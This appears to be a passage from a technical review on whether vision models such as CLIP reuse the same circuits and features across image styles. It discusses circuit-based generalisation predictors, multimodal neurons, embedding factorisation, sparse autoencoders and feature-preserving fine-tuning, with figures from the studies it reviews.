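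The theoretical case against CKA depends on rerouting, in which two networks produce the same activations through different internal connections. Banerjee and colleagues prove that CKA must then give the same value to a "robust" network and a "non-robust" one. But in this proof "non-robust" means only that the circuits differ in structure. The theorem therefore shows that CKA misses structural differences, and treating those differences as important requires the further assumption that they make the network less accurate in a new domain.

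A graph kernel can also report a large difference between two circuits that compute the same function through different connections. Nikankin and colleagues found such a case in their exchange experiments, where components with little overlap could perform each other's functions. Senthil Kumar found another in language models. After light additional training, a circuit on average about an eighth of the size of the one in the original model could carry a behaviour, while task accuracy stayed within five percentage points. Data are needed to determine whether CAS registers irrelevant changes more often than CKA misses important ones.

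Describing CAS as a prediction from "weights alone" also needs qualifying, because the method requires labelled images from several training domains, both to train the adapters and to find the circuits. Unlike most competing methods, it needs no images from the new domain.

### Predicting from depth and from changes in circuits

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, also used circuits to predict generalisation, but only in vision transformers. (They are not the Peng and colleagues who built DomainNet.) They weighted each connection by how much the output changed when they replaced its signal with an average one. From these weights they derived two measures, one for choosing between models before deployment and one for monitoring a single model afterwards.

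The first, Dependency Depth Bias, compares how strongly a model depends on deep and shallow layers:

$$
\mathrm{DDB}=\log\frac{\text{total weight of deep connections}}{\text{total weight of shallow connections}} .
$$

If the deep connections have a total weight of 6 and the shallow ones 2, the value is $\log 3\approx1.1$. Models with higher values tended to generalise better. The measure does not compare domains, so its success is evidence that circuits contain information about generalisation, but not that models generalise because domains share circuits.

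Peng, Ma and colleagues report that the measure improved on existing predictors by 13.4% on average. The gain depends on the kind of shift. The table averages the rank correlations that the supplement to *Inside-Out* lists for each pairing of training and test domain. These correlations are for the variant of the measure that uses connections into the output.

| Dataset | What changes | Dependency Depth Bias | Accuracy on the training domain |
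|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | visual style | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 0.84 | 0.71 |

For changes of style, ordinary accuracy ranked the models almost as well as the circuit measure did. On PACS, the circuit measure had a clearer advantage in linear fit, with an average $R^2$ of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for accuracy.

The second measure, the Circuit Shift Score, is closer to the sharing hypothesis. It measures the distance between a model's circuit on familiar images and its circuit on new ones, and a larger distance should mean lower accuracy. Peng, Ma and colleagues report an average improvement of 34.1% over other predictors. When Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on PACS, its correlation was 0.98, higher than that of CAS, though it had the advantage of using images from the new domains and additional calibration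 data.

In its PACS test, *Inside-Out* evaluates a model trained on sketches on nine domains, but these come from only three styles (art paintings, cartoons and photographs), each split randomly into three subsets. Subsets of one style should give nearly the same circuit distance and accuracy, so a high correlation requires little more than putting the three styles in the right order. ImageNet offers a broader range, with 27 test sets, but 25 of them are photographs with added blur, snow or frost. As with quickdraw, images that differ more from familiar ones could both change the circuits and reduce accuracy, without one causing the other.

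### Do the results extend to CLIP?

All 48 networks in the study by Banerjee and colleagues are supervised classifiers. *Inside-Out* comes closer to contrastive vision-language models, because two of its six starting points are CLIP image encoders, one from OpenAI and one trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. The other four are two encoders pretrained on ImageNet, one pretrained by filling in masked parts of images, and one with random weights. The team turned all six into classifiers by training either only the last layer or the whole network. *Inside-Out* uses neither CLIP's text encoder nor zero-shot classification.

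On PACS, the models that started from CLIP had the highest average accuracy in new domains:

| Starting point | Training domain (%) | New domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 92.1 | 69.5 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 91.3 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet, 21,000 classes | 96.6 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 92.2 | 65.8 |
| Masked images | 58.0 | 24.2 |
| Random weights | 47.7 | 20.1 |

The wide range makes prediction easier, because a measure that only separated the four strong starting points from the two weak ones would already rank many pairs of models correctly. The team does not report correlations for the CLIP models alone, so we don't know whether circuit similarity predicts which CLIP models generalise better.

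There is some reason to expect results from supervised models to carry over to vision-language models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that the circuits for detecting curves and positions behave similarly in CLIP, in the image-only encoder DINOv2 and in a supervised vision transformer. In all three, for example, detectors for lines at different angles combine into curve detectors. However, curves and positions are simple visual properties, and circuits for whole objects may depend more on whether a network learned from labels or captions.

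Both studies of image classifiers test domain generalisation or related changes in the data, but neither withholds a pairing of class and style. The nearest results on new combinations come from other kinds of model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the stability of a language model's circuits can predict compositional generalisation on reasoning tasks. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use an index to measure how consistently a transformer's intermediate representations respond when one component of the input changes. In the running example, the index would be high if changing a photograph to a sketch affected the representations of a cat and a dog in the same way. They prove that if the index is at least $\mathcal{M}_0$ on the training data, the additional error on new combinations is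 bounded by a term proportional to $1-\mathcal{M}_0$, plus standard statistical terms. Despite its name, the index is closer to a measure of linear factorisation than of circuit overlap.

The corresponding test for CLIP would be feasible, since Żukowska and colleagues have already extracted class circuits from a CLIP model, and Kempf and colleagues have trained many CLIP models on known mixtures. For each model, one could measure how similar the circuits are between familiar domains, both for the same class and for different classes. One could then check whether either measure predicts accuracy on the missing combinations better than the model's accuracy on familiar combinations does.

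## Evidence from large pretrained models

Kempf and colleagues trained small models so they could control the training data. The widely used CLIP and SigLIP models learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and nobody chose which classes appeared in which styles. These models are also much better than the small ones at recognising drawings. If shared representations and circuits make that possible, they should be easier to find in the larger models.

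### Neurons for one subject in several forms

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described single neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The best known is neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet version of CLIP. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of the character, and to pictures of the word "spider". For contrast, the team showed a person detector from InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

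Neuron 244 is a hand-picked example, so the team also inspected a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer. The team could interpret 76% of these, though an interpretable neuron does not necessarily respond across styles. Some neurons in that layer detect the style in which a picture was drawn, rendered or photographed. A layer with separate neurons for a character and a drawing style comes close to the factorised structure described earlier.

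Goh and colleagues ran their most detailed test on a neuron for Donald Trump, labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded to caricatures and effigies in many media as well as to photographs. The team found similar features in an earlier version of the model that learned to predict captions word by word, so neurons of this kind probably do not depend on the contrastive loss.

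We can infer little about the earlier layers from a shared neuron this close to the output. CLIP cannot recognise the written word "spider" with the leg and web detectors it uses on a photograph, so it must process the word and the animal differently at first and combine the results somewhere before neuron 244. Training favours this because captions containing "spider" accompany both kinds of image. The processing of photographs and drawings of Spider-Man may also converge only near the output. One could test this by switching off the earlier neurons that activate neuron 244 on photographs and checking whether it still responds to drawings.

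CLIP also represents much that no single neuron encodes. Most of the people it recognises have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a blog post about the same work, notes that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, although the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that this information lies along a direction or in some more complex structure.

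### How far pretrained embeddings are factorised

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh looked for such directions in two studies. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, two versions of the image-only encoder DINO and a supervised ResNet-50 on images that combine two concepts, such as a digit and its colour. They estimated a vector for each concept value from only two combinations that included it, then classified images of all the other combinations by comparing their embeddings with these vectors. If an embedding were perfectly factorised, this method would classify every image correctly.

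A simple readout worked well for some concepts and poorly for others. On computer-rendered animals in different settings, every model identified the setting with more than 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colours, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. With more flexible readouts, including small neural networks, every pretrained model beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all of them kept improving as the readout trained on more combinations.

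Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured the structure directly in many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. They averaged the embeddings of all images with a given concept value to get a vector for that value, then computed the $R^2$ score described earlier. Before scoring, they removed the parts of the embedding that linear readouts of the concepts do not use, and rescaled the rest so that a few directions with large variation could not dominate the result.

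On three datasets, the pretrained models scored between about 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The baseline matters because sums of concept vectors can fit a good deal by chance. Suppose that every combination in an $n\times n$ grid has an independent random vector. After subtracting the mean, the grid has $n^2-1$ degrees of freedom, and the concept vectors can fit $2(n-1)$ of them. The expected score is therefore

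$$
\frac{2(n-1)}{n^2-1}=\frac{2}{n+1},
$$

which is 0.5 for a grid of three by three and 0.18 for one of ten by ten. The pretrained models beat their baseline on every dataset, but roughly half of the variation in their embeddings does not fit the sum.

The angles between concepts match the theory more closely. In the pretrained models, directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, so they were nearly at right angles. Directions within the same concept had a similarity of about 0.54. In an encoder with random weights, the average similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.32.

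### Does factorisation go with accuracy?

Uselis and colleagues trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and measured their accuracy on combinations left out of training. Models with a higher $R^2$ were more accurate on all three datasets, and the encoder with random weights had both the lowest $R^2$ and the lowest accuracy. The pattern held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also held on two datasets when they used CLIP's text vectors instead of trained readouts.

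The $R^2$ score and the accuracy are not fully independent, because $R^2$ covers only the directions that the readouts use. If a model barely represents a concept, its readout will point in a fairly arbitrary direction, and that alone could make both scores low. Comparing models whose readouts are equally accurate on familiar combinations would help test whether $R^2$ still predicts accuracy on new ones.

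This is also not a direct test of the sharing hypothesis. Its concepts are properties such as shape, colour, position and background, not visual style. The combinations were guaranteed to be new only to the readout, because the encoder had already been trained on data the team could not control.

DINO learned from images alone, yet its embeddings follow the same pattern as CLIP's, so captions are not necessary for this structure, though they may strengthen it. In DINOv3, for example, changing an object's shape shifts the embedding by a nearly constant vector, as does changing its vertical position, and the two vectors are nearly orthogonal.

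### Unusual pairs of attributes and objects

In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (2024), Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tried to find combinations that were new to the encoder as well. They paired 140 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used SDXL Turbo, an image generator, to draw all 140,000 pairs. Human raters discarded images that did not show both the object and the attribute. After filtering out pairs that CLIP models might have trained on, about 21,000 pairs and 60,000 images remained. The dataset, called ImageNet-AO, includes images of a straw bathtub, a checkered platypus and a fluffy warplane.

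CLIP had to choose the right pair for each image from about 21,000. The better models chose correctly for more than 60% of the images. Dataset size alone did not determine the ranking. A model trained on a filtered version of CommonPool, a large web dataset, beat one trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more images.

Abbasi and colleagues argue that models do well on these pairs when their embeddings are disentangled, meaning that separate dimensions represent the object and the attribute. Several standard measures of disentanglement rose with accuracy and were higher for text embeddings than for image embeddings. The team then ran two tests on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes. In one, they found the 100 dimensions most useful for identifying each property, such as shape or wall colour, and counted how many of these the properties shared. In the other, they took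 two images that differed only in an object's colour and swapped the most important dimensions between their embeddings. They counted how many swaps it took before CLIP preferred a caption with the other colour.

| Training data and encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet-AO (%) | Dimensions in common | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, ViT-L/14 | 64.6 | 2 | 40 |
| LAION, ViT-B/16 | 61.6 | 5 | 60 |
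| LAION, ViT-B/32 | 61.1 | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 | 52.3 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/16 | 49.2 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/32 | 47.1 | 6 | 30 |
| CC, ResNet-50 | 26.6 | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC, ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 21 | 250 |

The team concludes that more accurate models need fewer exchanges. This is true within the LAION and OpenAI groups, but not between them. Every LAION model is more accurate than every OpenAI model and also needs more exchanges. Across the six transformers, the rank correlation between accuracy and the number of exchanges is +0.54, when it should be negative if the conclusion were right. The overall trend depends on the two ResNet-50 models, which learned from much less data.

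Counting dimensions is also a questionable way to measure this structure, because rotating all of CLIP's image and text vectors together changes the individual dimensions but leaves every cosine and every prediction the same. A factorised embedding needs separate directions for object and attribute, but these don't have to line up with individual dimensions.

Abbasi and colleagues took the vector of an image, added the text vector for a new adjective, such as "striped", and looked up the nearest image. They counted the result as correct if it showed the same object with the new attribute. Over 200 trials per model, the success rate was 36% for a CLIP model trained on the DataComp dataset, 27% for one trained on LAION, 22% for one trained on OpenAI's data and about 9% for both ResNet-50 models. Adding vectors therefore works to some extent, and the models rank in the same order by accuracy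 on ImageNet-AO, which tests unusual pairs of attributes and objects. The models that did better also learned from more data, though, and may be better at most tasks.

### Where the structure comes from

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the separation of objects and attributes starts in language, where they are separate words, and that contrastive training passes it on to the image encoder. In their mathematical argument, they treat this training as maximising the mutual information between image and text embeddings, which is the amount of information each contains about the other.

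The argument has a gap, because mutual information doesn't change when we mix the parts of an embedding reversibly. Let $x_1$ encode the object and $x_2$ the attribute. The pair $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ contains the same information, but each part depends on both concepts, so maximising mutual information doesn't favour the separated version. A more direct argument is that the loss pulls each image vector towards the vector of its caption. If caption vectors are sums of an object part and an attribute part, image vectors should become approximate sums too. But language cannot be the only source of the structure, since DINO also has it and is trained without captions.

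### Which combinations were absent from training?

To exclude familiar pairs, Abbasi and colleagues searched the captions of four collections (LAION, CommonPool, YFCC and CC) and dropped a pair if both words occurred anywhere in the same caption. They then searched the same collections for images similar to the generated ones and had people judge whether the matches were too close.

OpenAI's training data is private and SigLIP's was not among the collections searched, so we can only guess that the pairs were new to those models. Captions also leave out much of what a picture shows. Someone who posts a photograph of a purple crayfish may write only "crayfish", and the search for similar images would find it only if it looked enough like the generated one. The filtering also favours easier pairs, because a pair could enter the dataset only if another network trained on web images had drawn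 it successfully.

Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M and found that most possible pairs never do. Their examples of rare or missing pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple". However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found millions of renditions in the same dataset, so it almost certainly contains ordinary classes in ordinary styles, such as sketches of lions, whether or not the captions mention the style.

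We cannot tell by measuring a pretrained CLIP model how it acquired a lion feature that responds to both photographs and sketches. The encoder may have learned the feature from photographs and then applied it to sketches, as the sharing hypothesis proposes. It may equally have been trained on thousands of captioned sketches of lions and learned from them to group such sketches with photographs of lions.

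### Do features from photographs also describe drawings?

Sparse autoencoders can show in more detail which features a pretrained model uses in each style. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained one on the second-to-last layer of a CLIP vision transformer. The autoencoder has 49,152 features and processes each image patch separately, so it shows where in the image a feature is active.

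In one example, two images showed hens in different domains. One feature was active on the hen in both images, while others, such as those for yellow and netting, were active in only one. The sharing hypothesis predicts this pattern in an intermediate layer, but the example is a single pair of images chosen as an illustration.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues ran a broader test in *Sparse CLIP* (2026), although for another purpose. They evaluated Prisma, an existing SAE for CLIP trained only on ImageNet, whose images are almost all photographs. They replaced CLIP's activations at a late layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured zero-shot accuracy. The test sets included ImageNet-Sketch and also ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as cartoons and sculptures.

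| Test set | Original CLIP (%) | With SAE reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 56.4 | 55.7 |

With this SAE, accuracy fell slightly less on drawings than on photographs. If CLIP represented drawings with features that never occur in photographs, the SAE should have lost those features, and accuracy should have fallen much more on drawings. Features learned from photographs are therefore enough to describe what CLIP needs to classify drawings.

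The result is weaker than it looks because Prisma uses an average of about 900 features per image to reconstruct a layer with only 768 dimensions. With so many features available, an SAE might reconstruct a sketch of a lion and a photograph of one from different sets of features. To check, we would need to compare the active features, as Kempf and colleagues did for their own models.

Qin and colleagues also trained a sparse version of CLIP. They enlarged the final embedding to 55,296 dimensions and set negative values to zero, so that fewer than 1% of the dimensions are active for a typical image. The sparse model scored 91.0% on ImageNet-R and 66.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 90.6% and 67.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained in the same way. Because its features come from the contrastive training itself, one could measure how many of them photographs and sketches share without fitting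 an SAE afterwards.

### Switching features off

A feature can be active without affecting the prediction. To find out which features do affect it, Lim and colleagues switched off some of their SAE's features and ran the rest of CLIP on the altered reconstruction. Accuracy on ImageNet was 68.3% for the original model, 64.8% with all SAE features on, and 0.1% with all of them off. Switching off the features most often active for each class lowered accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number became large.

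The same method could test whether CLIP uses the same features across styles. One would switch off the features that matter most for photographs of lions and measure the accuracy on sketches of lions. If accuracy fell as much on sketches as on photographs, CLIP would have to be using the same features for both. Lim and colleagues selected the features separately for each dataset, so their experiment does not answer this question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) also removed features from CLIP, grouped by how much they depend on the surrounding image, but measured the effect on standard benchmarks and not across styles.

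### Adapting CLIP with the features it already has

Another way to look for sharing is to adapt CLIP to a new kind of image and check whether it needs new features. Lim and colleagues examined MaPLe, a method that leaves CLIP's weights alone and trains a few extra input tokens for the image and text encoders. For each of 11 datasets, MaPLe trained on a few images from half of the classes. The team then compared which SAE features were highly active for each class before and after. Four of the datasets show the range of outcomes:

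| Dataset | Features active before and after | Features active only after | Accuracy on trained classes (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 10.8 | 0.0 | 56.3 → 88.1 | 69.3 → 68.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.1 | 0.1 | 69.9 → 73.8 | 67.2 → 68.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 → 75.2 | 53.4 → 55.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 42.6 → 73.1 | 62.4 → 55.8 |

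Adaptation raised accuracy on Flowers102 by 32 points with almost no change in which features were active. CLIP already had the features it needed to tell the flowers apart, and adaptation changed how it linked those features to class names. On EuroSAT, more than a third of the features active after adaptation were not highly active before. Satellite images look very different from most pictures on the web, so this result fits the idea that existing features are useful in a new domain only if that domain resembles familiar ones.

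However, the last column shows that adaptation did not improve accuracy on classes without training images in Flowers102 or EuroSAT. On EuroSAT, accuracy on these classes fell by almost 7 points. The new links between features and names were mostly specific to the trained classes, even where the features were general.

The design also makes feature reuse likely, because MaPLe cannot change CLIP's weights and the SAE can describe the adapted model only in terms of features it learned from the original. The result is quite different when researchers retrain the encoder itself.

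### Fine-tuning while preserving features

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) controlled how much CLIP's features could change during training, then measured accuracy on other kinds of image. Their study is therefore closer to a causal test than work that only observes a finished model.

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet in the standard way, by updating all the weights of the image encoder, changed its representation a great deal. Only 19% of the features that had been active for an image were still active afterwards, as measured with an SAE trained on the original model. This figure is rough because the SAE could no longer reconstruct the new embeddings at all, but CKA between the old and new embeddings also fell to 0.40.

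Their own method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the training loss. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's embedding since the start of fine-tuning, $\Delta s$ the change in its SAE features, and $W_d$ the SAE's dictionary. Let $s_k$ be the current activation of feature $k$, out of $p$ features, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the feature was active in the original model and 0 otherwise. The penalties are

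$$
\lambda_1\left\|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\right\|_2^2+\lambda_2\,\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k| .
$$

The first term penalises any change that the SAE's features cannot express. The second penalises features that were not active for the image before fine-tuning, but the model can still strengthen or weaken those that were. For example, the original CLIP classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the schooner feature was still active, but the pirate-ship feature had become stronger and the model classified the picture correctly.

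The team compared SAE-FT with several other methods. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original models. The "L2 penalty" penalises the squared size of $\Delta r$, whatever its direction. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two sets of photographs.

| Method | Features kept | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average under shift |
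|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 100% | 68.3 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 19% | 81.3 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 43% | 81.7 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 64.4 |
| L2 penalty | 67% | 82.8 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 78% | 82.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 64.6 |

All the fine-tuned models were trained on ImageNet, which is almost entirely photographs. SAE-FT raised accuracy on sketches by 5.1 points. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on photographs nearly as much as SAE-FT did, but it raised accuracy on sketches by only 0.8 points and lowered it on renditions by 6.4. Learning from photographs thus improved accuracy on drawings much more when the encoder kept more of its original features, as the sharing hypothesis would predict.

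It is much less clear that the features themselves are responsible. Going from 43% to 78% of features kept raised the average by only 0.2 points, and WiSE-FT, which kept the fewest of the three, did best on both renditions and sketches. The L2 penalty takes no account of features and performed almost exactly as well as SAE-FT. Any method that keeps the encoder close to its starting point may work, whether or not it targets features. (For standard fine-tuning and WiSE-FT, the accuracies come from earlier papers, so the models behind them may not be the same ones in which the team counted features.)

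The percentage of features kept also compares two models on the same images, so it does not measure how many features two styles share within one model. A fine-tuned encoder could keep most of its features while photographs and sketches came to share fewer of them, or the reverse. Morelli and colleagues could check this with their existing tools by measuring the feature overlap between photographs and sketches of each class before and after fine-tuning.

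SAE-FT had a larger advantage on iWildCam, the wildlife-camera dataset on which contrastive pretraining had barely helped. On images from new cameras, its F1 score was 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty and 35.6 for standard fine-tuning. The original CLIP scored only 11.0, so the model had to change substantially. When the model has to change this much, letting it reweight its existing features may work better than holding the whole embedding in place, though the SAE-FT score varied by 1.6 points between runs. On FMoW, a satellite-image dataset, SAE-FT and the L2 penalty tied at 42.8%.
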